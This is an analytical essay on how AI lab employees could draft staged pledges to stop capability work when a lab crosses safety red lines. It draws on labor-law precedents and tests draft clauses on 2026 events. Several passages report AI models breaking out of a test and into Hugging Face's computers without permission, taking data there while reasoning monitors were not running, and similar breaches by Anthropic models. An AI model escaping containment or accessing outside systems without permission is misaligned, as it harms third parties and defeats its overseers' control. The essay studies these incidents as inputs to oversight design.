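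| Stage | Effect on false alarms | Effect on bargaining | Effect on signatories' nerve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private query | Clears up misunderstandings | The lab can fix a lapse without embarrassment | Easy to send, and easy to drop |
| Formal notice | Signatories have to name the clause and the facts | Shows that the threat is serious | Commits the group in writing |
| Time to answer or cure | The lab can produce evidence | The lab can still avoid the whole cost | People can prepare, or lose heart |
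| Finding | Someone other than the complainant checks | Narrows the talks to a remedy | Nobody has to rely on their own judgment alone |
| Pledged action | None | The lab pays until it meets the ending condition | Everyone starts on the same day |

The private query could prevent many false alarms, because the lab may have an innocent explanation that the complaining team hasn't heard. In the earlier example, staff raised 125 alarms, of which 30 concerned real crossings. Suppose the lab explains away 80% of the false alarms but also 10% of the real crossings. That leaves 27 real crossings and 19 false alarms, so the chance that an alarm is correct rises from 24% to 59%. If the panel of five then finds a crossing by simple majority, it will be right 88% of the time, compared with 62% without the query. The visa holder would act at 88% but not at 62%. The deterrent weakens only slightly, because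 crossing the line would add 45% of *L* to the lab's expected costs instead of 49%.

A cure period can weaken the deterrent much more. A lab that can always repair a breach after notice never incurs *L*. It could switch off an expensive safeguard, wait for a complaint, and switch it back on 29 days later. Drafters can limit this by allowing only one cure per clause each year, so that a repeated breach goes straight to the adjudicator.

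The waiting period is the most valuable part of the process for bargaining. A comment under *What if AI safety employees unionised* compares resignation to a nuclear bomb, because people who have resigned have no bargaining power left. But a long wait also gives signatories time to change their minds. If 5% of the remaining signatories withdrew each week, about 80% of the original group would be left after 30 days and just over half after 90. The May 2026 proposal *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race* would let people revoke a pledge if their circumstances change. A staged pledge could allow this until the group sends formal notice, and after that only for people who leave the lab.

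The lab also needs a deadline. According to *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner emailed three senior Google executives about the company's work with ICE and never got a reply. He later sent Hassabis a 25-page proposal with contract terms for a military deal. Hassabis passed it to policy staff, and by Turner's account nothing came of it before Google signed. Google could ignore both approaches without consequences.

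A pledge also needs a deadline for ending talks, not just for starting them, whether or not management acts in good faith. Google DeepMind answered its UK staff's ten-day deadline by offering talks, which CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026) announced on May 20. Then, 176 days later, the unions asked for a ballot. A union officer quoted by Bot Mutiny complained that management had treated the matter as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while the company said it had acted in good faith throughout.

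### The "Never Again" pledge

Tech workers have tried a pledge with stages before. In December 2016, a group led by Leigh Honeywell, then a security manager at the software company Slack, published the "Never Again" pledge in response to President-elect Donald Trump's proposals for mass deportations and a registry of Muslims. The pledge came out the day before technology executives were due to meet him. Digital.NYC reports that Honeywell dismissed petitions as supplication and wanted a statement of what people would do "given a particular circumstance".

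One promise had no conditions. Signatories refused to take part in creating databases that the US government could use to target people by race, religion or national origin. They also promised to argue at work for collecting less sensitive data, destroying high-risk datasets safely and encrypting communications. If they discovered misuse of data at their organization that they considered illegal or unethical, they would take these steps:

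1. work with colleagues and leaders to correct it;
2. if they could not stop it, speak out publicly and blow the whistle responsibly, without endangering users;
3. if they had the authority, use every available legal defense to stop it;
4. if they lacked that authority and their organization forced them to take part, resign "rather than comply".

The pledge had about 60 signatures on its release day, according to the ACLU, a civil liberties group. neveragain.tech's *Where to go from here* says that more than 2,500 people signed within a week, after which the organizers stopped publishing names because checking them by hand was exhausting the volunteers. Fast Company (2018) gives the final count as 2,843.

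neveragain.tech's *About the pledge organizers* contrasts the group's "specific, action-oriented pledge" with vague petitions. The refusal to build databases is specific, but the steps for escalating an objection are much less so. Each signatory decides what counts as unethical, and the pledge sets no time limit on persuasion, so someone could spend years raising concerns with managers without breaking it. Signatories also have to resign only if they are forced to help, so they could stay while colleagues built the database.

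Within days of the pledge's launch, Apple, Google and Uber said they would not help build a Muslim registry. The ACLU credits the activism for this, though the companies also faced wider public pressure. Because the companies refused, their employees who had signed the pledge did not have to refuse the work themselves.

The evidence that employees took the early steps is stronger than the evidence that anyone took the last one, resignation. The Migration Policy Institute's *Cubicle Activism*, a 2019 review, describes staff petitions against contracts with immigration agencies and suggests the pledge created the conditions for them. Few of these campaigns succeeded. The review doesn't mention anyone resigning under the pledge. Digital.NYC links the pledge to the Google engineers who quit in 2018 over Project Maven and Dragonfly, but does not show that any of them had signed it.

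A closer test came in 2025, when ICE agreed to pay the data company Palantir $30 million for "near real-time visibility" into migrants' movements. In the pledge's preamble, signatories had refused to "facilitate mass deportations". Michigan Public (2025) reports that 13 people condemned Palantir's work in a letter, but all had already left the company. They told GBH that resistance among tech workers had been muted in Trump's second term (*Former Palantir workers condemn company's work with Trump administration*, 2025). Some signatories may have resigned privately, but no public record shows anyone citing the pledge as the reason.

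### "Good reason" clauses

Some executives' contracts set out a much more exact sequence in a "good reason" clause, which lets the executive resign and still collect severance if the employer makes their job substantially worse. US tax rules treat pay after a dismissal differently from pay that someone can collect just by choosing to leave, so they must identify resignations that the employer effectively forced. The regulation includes a safe harbor, a set of terms that guarantees that a resignation counts as forced (Internal Revenue Service, 2025).

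The contract must list the events that count, such as a material cut in base pay or duties, a material change in where the person works, or a material breach of the employment agreement. The events must occur without the employee's consent. The contract must require the employee to give notice within a set period of no more than 90 days after the condition first arises, and must give the employer at least 30 days after notice to remedy it without owing the severance. It must also require the employee to leave within a set period of no more than two years. A contract could, for example, require notice within 30 days and allow 60 days for the remedy.

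| Part of the clause | Tax safe harbor | Equivalent in a pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Event | A listed, material change for the worse | A listed breach that matters |
| Employee's role | No consent to the change | No signatory engineered the breach |
| Notice | Within 90 days of its first existence | Within a set time of its discovery |
| Cure | At least 30 days | A fixed maximum |
| Exit | Within two years | A date on which the action is due |
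| Reward | The same severance as after a dismissal | None, unless the lab agrees |

Drafters should change two of these terms. The 90-day limit should run from when the problem becomes known. Counting from when it began works for a pay cut, which an executive notices at once. But the gap in Anthropic's filters for contractors lasted eleven months, and a 90-day limit counted from its start would have expired long before the public learned of it. The cure period also needs a maximum length instead of a minimum, because signatories are trying to stop something that may get worse every week.

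### Strike notice

British strike law has a shorter timetable. Under the UK government's *Code of practice on industrial action ballots and notice to employers*, a union must give an employer at least ten days' written notice before a strike begins (14 days until February 2026). The notice must include the start date, how many workers the union expects to take part, their job categories and workplaces, and how the union arrived at the numbers, but it doesn't have to name anyone.

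A union that has given strike notice can go ahead whatever the employer offers, so the notice is not a cure period. But the ten days give both sides a last chance to settle and give the employer time to prepare. *Beyond the Employment Rights Act February trade union measures take effect*, by the law firm Freshfields, points out that the shorter period leaves employers less time for either, especially if a union times its notice to include a weekend or public holiday. An AI lab might use the time to finish the disputed work or train replacements, so longer notice doesn't necessarily make a settlement more likely.

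The legal protection depends on a union holding a proper ballot, so signatories can't obtain it by copying the ten-day notice period into a private pledge. Two other rules are still worth borrowing. A ballot authorizes action for only 12 months, so an old vote can't commit people indefinitely. If a union suspends a continuous strike for talks, it normally has to give notice again before resuming, unless it has agreed on a restart date with the employer. A pledge should set a restart date before any suspension, so that the lab can't trigger a new notice period by offering to talk.

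### What the wait costs

AI models keep improving during warning and review periods. At METR's estimated doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, time horizons grow by a factor of 2^(*d*/110) in *d* days. The last column shows how long the 27-hour horizon that METR reported in November would become at this rate.

| Wait | Where the figure comes from | Growth | New horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
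| 10 days | UK strike notice | 1.07-fold | 29 hours |
| 30 days | Shortest cure period in the tax safe harbor | 1.2-fold | 33 hours |
| 90 days | Latest date for notice in the safe harbor | 1.8-fold | 48 hours |
| 120 days | Latest notice plus the shortest cure | 2.1-fold | 58 hours |
| 176 days | From the union's announcement of talks to its request for a ballot | 3-fold | 82 hours |

Drafters can compensate for the delay by setting a lower trigger. If they want work to stop when a model reaches 40 hours, and the warning and review stages take 90 days, the process should begin at about 23 hours, a level public models had already passed by November. A 30-day process could begin at 33 hours.

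The harm from waiting depends on the breach, while growth in horizons measures how fast the field moves. A training run with four weeks left will finish inside a 30-day cure period, and the signatories will then be arguing about a model that already exists. Even ten days may be too long. In May 2025, Anthropic edited its rule on insider theft only eight days before it activated the protections that the rule covered.

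Signatories will disagree about how much delay is worthwhile. If the panel of five made 100 findings without anyone first asking the lab for an explanation, and 62 were correct, a review that included that question would prevent about 30 false alarms but miss about six real crossings. The colleague considers a missed crossing four times as bad as a false alarm. Counting each false alarm as one unit, the review gives the colleague a net gain of only about 6 units (30.4 − 24.8). Stopping the remaining 56 crossings is worth about 223 units, so the colleague gains only if the delay forfeits less than 2.5% of that value. If the harm would build up evenly over a year, the longest acceptable review is nine days. The visa holder would not act on findings made without a review, so a pledge that needs both signatories should include a short one.

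### Stopping only the disputed work

A standstill, in which signatories stop only the disputed work during the review, can reduce the harm from delay. If the complaint concerns one training run, the signatories working on it would move to other projects and everyone else would carry on. The other signatories would promise not to take over the stopped work. If enough of the people the run depends on had signed, the lab could not simply finish it before the adjudicator ruled.

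One objection is that a standstill is already the pledged action. Signatories would be refusing work before anyone had found a breach, which the stages are supposed to prevent. Managers might also see little difference between refusing to work on one model and refusing to work on any. US labor law generally doesn't protect employees who stay on the job but refuse part of it, so a standstill could leave signatories with less protection than a full strike.

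Whether the objection succeeds depends on how the lab treats people who join a standstill. Suppose a mistaken standstill harms a signatory a fifth as much as a mistaken stoppage, and a justified standstill prevents half as much harm as a justified stoppage. The visa holder's cutoff then falls from 75% to 55%. A complaint that remains after the private query is 59% likely to be correct, so the visa holder could join a standstill then and wait for the panel's finding before doing more. But if the lab dismisses people just as readily for a standstill, a mistaken one harms the visa holder as much as a mistaken stoppage would, and the cutoff rises to 86%.

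A right to refuse particular projects, agreed with the employer in advance, would largely remove this risk. Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that Google DeepMind's London staff want a collective agreement to include this right, so they can withdraw from work that might help governments kill civilians indiscriminately or conduct surveillance. Without such a right, drafters should treat a standstill as a smaller pledged action with its own trigger, and tell signatories so before they sign.

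### Breaches that can't be cured

A lab can switch a safeguard back on or publish a missing report. It can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, although it can't undo what people did with the model in the meantime. It can't recall model weights that it has released for anyone to download. A military contract may also be hard to undo. Abdalla reports in *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide* that companies have adapted to worker activism with more retaliation and with contract clauses that prevent cancellation in response to worker pressure.

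A 30-day cure period doesn't help when a lab can't undo a breach. The pledge should list irreversible breaches in advance and skip the cure period for them. After notice, an adjudicator should still decide whether the breach occurred, because the accusation can be wrong. For a public release, the adjudicator might need only two or three days to confirm that it happened without the required report.

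The warning and review stages would work better if they ran before the lab acts. The trigger could come when managers schedule a release or start negotiating a contract, while the lab can still change its plans. Signatories would then need to learn of the plan in time, and often they won't. Google employees, for example, sent their letter about classified work on the day the company signed the contract.

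Some breaches fall between these cases. A lab that trained a model without promised safeguards can't undo the training, but it can encrypt the model and stop using it, as OpenAI did with its break-in prototype. Drafters could accept that as a cure if an outside evaluator confirms that nobody is using the model. Unless the pledge defines what counts as a cure, the adjudicator would have to decide whether a breach was curable before deciding whether it happened, and the lab could delay the process by arguing about it.

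### Going back to work

The condition for ending the action should match the breach. If the lab dropped a safeguard, signatories could return to work when an outside evaluator confirms that the safeguard is running again. The lab should also have to reinstate anyone it dismissed for taking part. Otherwise it could restore the safeguard and still get rid of the people who had complained.

An incurable breach needs another condition for ending the stoppage, because there is nothing to restore. The pledge could require a substitute, such as an independent investigation and outside approval of the next release, or it could set a fixed period. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race* has signatories walk away for "at least K months". That sets the earliest date they may return, but not when the stoppage ends. "Three months, unless signatories vote to renew" would set both.

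Every stoppage should also have an end date, in case the condition for ending it proves impossible to meet or the evaluator never reports. The exception is when a lab refuses the evaluator access, since a fixed end date would reward the lab for waiting. In that case, the signatories could vote on whether to continue.

Signatories also need a way to accept less than they demanded. OpenAI's staff did this informally in 2023, when they stayed even though Adam D'Angelo, one of the directors they had told to resign, kept his seat. A British union can call off a strike without a ballot. Signatories have no union leaders to make that decision, so the pledge should let a majority accept a settlement and set one date for everyone to return. Otherwise those with the most to lose would probably go back first, and the lab could wait for the rest to follow.

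## A draft clause tested on four events of 2026

Drafters who want a panel, a notice period and a return date in one pledge have to decide which of these are worth the space. Testing clauses on real events helps because it shows which words people would have argued about. The three clauses below, one for each view, are illustrations written for this reference, and no group of employees is known to have adopted them.

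Tied to the lab's policy:

> I will stop capability work if my lab trains or uses a model past a capability threshold in its safety framework, as worded today, without the safeguards the framework requires.

Fixed line:

> I will stop capability work if my lab trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, or if one of its models enters another organization's computer systems without permission.

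Judgement:

> I will stop capability work if I judge that my lab has taken a serious and avoidable risk of catastrophe.

Suppose employees of Anthropic and OpenAI had signed all three on January 5, 2026. "As worded today" would then mean version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework. The test makes the clauses look better than it should, because they were drafted after the events. Few people would have thought in January to include the words about break-ins.

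| Event | Tied to policy | Fixed line | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| February: Anthropic replaces its policy | Does not fire: "trains or uses" | Does not fire: no training run or break-in | Disputed: "taken" |
| July: OpenAI's models break out of a test and into Hugging Face | Disputed: "past a capability threshold" and "requires" | Fires: "without permission" | Disputed: "catastrophe" |
| November: Anthropic states that it has met its automated-research threshold, based on what it expects | Does not fire: "a model" | Does not fire: no training run or break-in | Disputed: "taken" |
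| December: Anthropic discloses that most of its 2026 models used under 10^26 operations | Does not fire: "capability" | Does not fire for most models, unknown for the largest: "more than" | Does not fire on the number alone: "risk" |

Only one of the twelve results is a clear yes. A "no" is a mistake only if the signatories wanted the pledge to cover that event, and they could reasonably disagree about that for all four events.

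### The words that decided the results

The February event doesn't trigger the policy clause because editing a document is neither training nor using a model. In July, the outcome depends on whether the prototype was "Critical", but settling that would still have left room for dispute, because the halt that OpenAI promises at that level lasts only until it has specified safeguards that "would meet a Critical standard". *OpenAI has already ended an internal pause*, a post on the Alignment Forum, calls this exit condition circular. OpenAI ends the halt by writing the standard itself, so in July "the safeguards the framework requires" did not refer to a definite list. In OpenAI's defense, it would have been hard in 2025 to list the right safeguards for a model nobody had built.

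Signatories could also have argued from the "High" level, which OpenAI assigned to GPT-5.6 Sol. The framework requires safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment" of a model that is "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' written reasoning did not run on these tests. But signatories would have had to decide whether a test counts as a deployment.

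In November the policy clause fails because it refers to "a model", while Anthropic's announcement was about the pace of progress it expected across its models. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic stated in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, that it doesn't consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Signatories who had frozen version 2.2 would also be using an older definition of automated research, which the announcement did not address.

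For the judgement clause, OpenAI supplied much of the evidence that the July risk was avoidable. It wrote that the incident "should never have occurred", and that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. Whether "catastrophe" applies is harder to settle. The agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face, and OpenAI's own customers lost nothing, but OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" about losing control of its models.

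The word "taken" makes the clause hard to apply to the February and November events. One signatory could hold that Anthropic took a risk when it dropped its promise, while another could answer that it takes a risk only when it trains something the promise would have ruled out. In November, signatories would also have needed to know what Anthropic expected from its future models, but Zinner notes that those forecasts were among the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

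### A combined clause

The next draft drops the compute limit because most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below it. It counts a lab's admission that it "cannot rule out" a threshold as a trigger, because OpenAI said only that much when it first announced Astra's abilities in August. It also replaces "catastrophe" with the figures in California's SB 53.

> 1. I will stop capability work if my lab, or anyone working for it:
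>     - removes or narrows its promise, quoted in the annex, not to develop or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards;
>     - announces that it has met, or cannot rule out having met, a capability threshold, and no outside evaluator publicly confirms within 30 days that the promised safeguards are running; or
>     - runs a model that enters another organization's computers without permission and takes data or executes code there.
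> 2. I will also stop if my lab does anything else that a reasonable engineer would call a serious and avoidable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage.
> 3. My lab's promises and thresholds are those in the attached safety framework, in force on January 5, 2026, and any it adds later.
> 4. A panel of five signatories named in the annex decides by majority whether the lab crossed a line. If METR publicly states that the lab refused it information it needed, the panel must rule that the lab did. If the panel misses its deadline, the substitute named in the annex decides within a week.
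> 5. The panel first gives the lab written notice and 14 days to explain or repair the breach, or three days if the lab cannot repair it or has committed it before. The panel rules on the last day unless the lab has repaired the breach.
> 6. I will return to work when an outside evaluator confirms the repair and the lab has reinstated anyone it dismissed for taking part, when most signatories accept a settlement, or after three months unless most vote to continue. Stopping work is not resigning.

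The dates in the next table assume that the panel gives notice as soon as it can.

| Event | Result | Words that decide it |
|---|---|---|
| February: policy replaced | Fires on March 10, unless Anthropic restores the promise first | "removes or narrows" |
| July: break-in | Fires on July 24, three days after OpenAI's disclosure | "without permission and takes data" |
| November: threshold met on expectation | Undecided on December 5. The 30 days end on December 10, so the panel could not rule before December 24 | "promised safeguards" |
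| December: models under 10^26 operations | Does not fire | None, since the draft has no compute limit |

Under the combined clause, the panel can reach a definite answer about the break-in without settling whether the prototype was "Critical". The word "narrows" also covers the February change, in which Anthropic retained limited promises to delay and could have cited them as proof that it had not removed its commitment altogether. The panel would have needed its own copy of the old text to show that the commitment had been narrowed. Anthropic's policy page links a marked-up comparison with the previous text for versions 3.1 to 3.3, but not for version 3.0.

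### Where it still goes wrong

The February change would trigger the clause even for signatories who agreed with Karnofsky that the new policy was better. The panel can rule only on whether Anthropic narrowed the promise, and cannot excuse a narrowing because the policy improved. Letting it do so would reopen the dispute the red line was meant to avoid.

The line about break-ins doesn't distinguish well between incidents. Axios reported that after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic found evidence that its own models had breached real systems during tests. If those models took data or ran code, the clause would have stopped work at both labs in the same summer, whether or not the incidents were equally serious. Some signatories would want that, while others would want to exempt a lab that found and reported the problem itself.

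The return condition also suits the break-in poorly, because OpenAI couldn't undo the break-in and so no evaluator could confirm a repair. Without a settlement, signatories would have stayed out until late October, even though OpenAI restarted its largest training run under new security rules on August 28. A drafter could substitute a condition the lab can meet, such as an evaluator's confirmation that every test with reduced safeguards is now monitored. The drafter would have to put that condition in the annex before knowing what kind of incident to expect.

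The November event is hard to judge because it is unclear what Anthropic had promised. The company could say that its policy only sets out plans for this threshold, so it has no promise left to fulfill. If the panel agreed, an evaluator would have nothing to confirm, and the panel would still have to decide whether the missing confirmation counted against the lab. The drafters can avoid this by listing in the annex the safeguards they expect at each threshold, but they would then be writing part of the safety policy themselves.

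The phrase "cannot rule this out" may also be too broad. It fits OpenAI's August statement about Astra exactly, but it is unclear whether it covers Anthropic's admission that its assessment of Mythos 5.2 was "uncertain". Nearly all honest assessments of a powerful model involve some uncertainty. If every admission of uncertainty started the 30 days, labs would learn to omit such admissions.

Signatories might miss an announcement. Anthropic made its November statement in an amended securities filing, and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. A lab may also recognize late that it has crossed a threshold. In a November 2 version of the filing, Anthropic acknowledged that it had "in the past not identified" a significant acceleration in its development until afterward. The default for refused access would not help here, because METR saw the evidence.

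Without a compute limit, the December disclosure causes no dispute, but no listed event covers a large training run that the lab keeps to itself. Limits based on pretraining loss may become a better option. Under Pachocki's proposal, as Kaplan describes it, a lab would promise not to cross each limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a stated milestone. If a lab adopted such limits, drafters could list "trains past its published limit before announcing the milestone" as an event, but employees would still need to learn the loss of an unreleased model.

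A less obvious problem with the general standard is that the pledge uses California's harm figures, which are much lower than OpenAI's. OpenAI's framework covers "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An OpenAI engineer might therefore have to stop work over a risk of 200 deaths that the company's framework was never designed to track. Raising the pledge's figures to OpenAI's level would remove the mismatch, but it would also exclude accidents that most signatories would consider terrible. The draft also leaves open whether a risk is "avoidable" when a competitor would take it anyway, so the panel would have to settle that question.

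Finally, the three listed events and the general standard can each trigger the clause, so there are four possible sources of false alarms. If each had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one would be 19% (1 − 0.95^4). The 14-day notice period is also longer than the nine days that the colleague in the earlier example could accept.

### What the length costs

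The combined clause has 276 words, excluding the annex, compared with 21 in the naive clause. The closest published model, the draft pledge in *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race*, is one 37-word sentence. It can be that short because its only condition is the number of signatures.

Every added part gives someone a reason not to sign. An employee may accept the listed events but distrust the panel, or accept the panel but refuse to let METR's statement decide anything. The organizers of an international call for AI red lines chose not to center their text on "extinction risk" because most of the heads of state and organizations they wanted would not have signed. thezvi thinks vagueness similarly helped "Pacing the Frontier" gather signatures.

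But a pledge should be judged by how many people would act on it, and a longer text could do better on that measure. Suppose 500 people would sign the naive clause, and each of the six numbered parts puts off 8% of those still willing. About 303 would then sign the combined clause (500 × 0.92^6). If disputes over the naive wording meant that only 40% of its signatories stopped work on the same day, 200 people would stop. The combined clause would match that if 66% of its signatories acted. Nobody has measured any of these percentages at a lab. If each part put off 15% instead, only 189 people would sign the combined clause, too few to match the naive clause even if all of them acted.

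Length also makes the promise harder to remember. A signatory who hears about a break-in has to recall that it counts only if the model took data or executed code, that the notice lasts three days instead of 14, and that the panel has to rule before anyone stops. Clause 3 also makes the panel's work harder, because Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, and the panel would have to check each one for new promises while keeping earlier promises in force.

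One remedy is to put everything except the promise itself in the annex:

> I will stop capability work if the panel finds that my lab has crossed a line in the attached rules.

Anyone can understand and repeat that sentence, but some people would sign it without reading the rules. A signatory who discovers during a crisis that the rules cover a policy rewrite may not feel obliged to stop work over one.

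Before they settle the text, drafters could use the survey of lab employees proposed in *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race* to find out which parts are worth keeping. Different respondents would read different drafts, each with one part missing, and a description of a case like the July break-in. They would then say whether they would sign the pledge and whether they think it would require them to stop work. Answers about a hypothetical case are weak evidence of what people would do with their jobs at stake. But if half the respondents disagreed with the rest about what the clause required, the drafters would know the wording needed more work.
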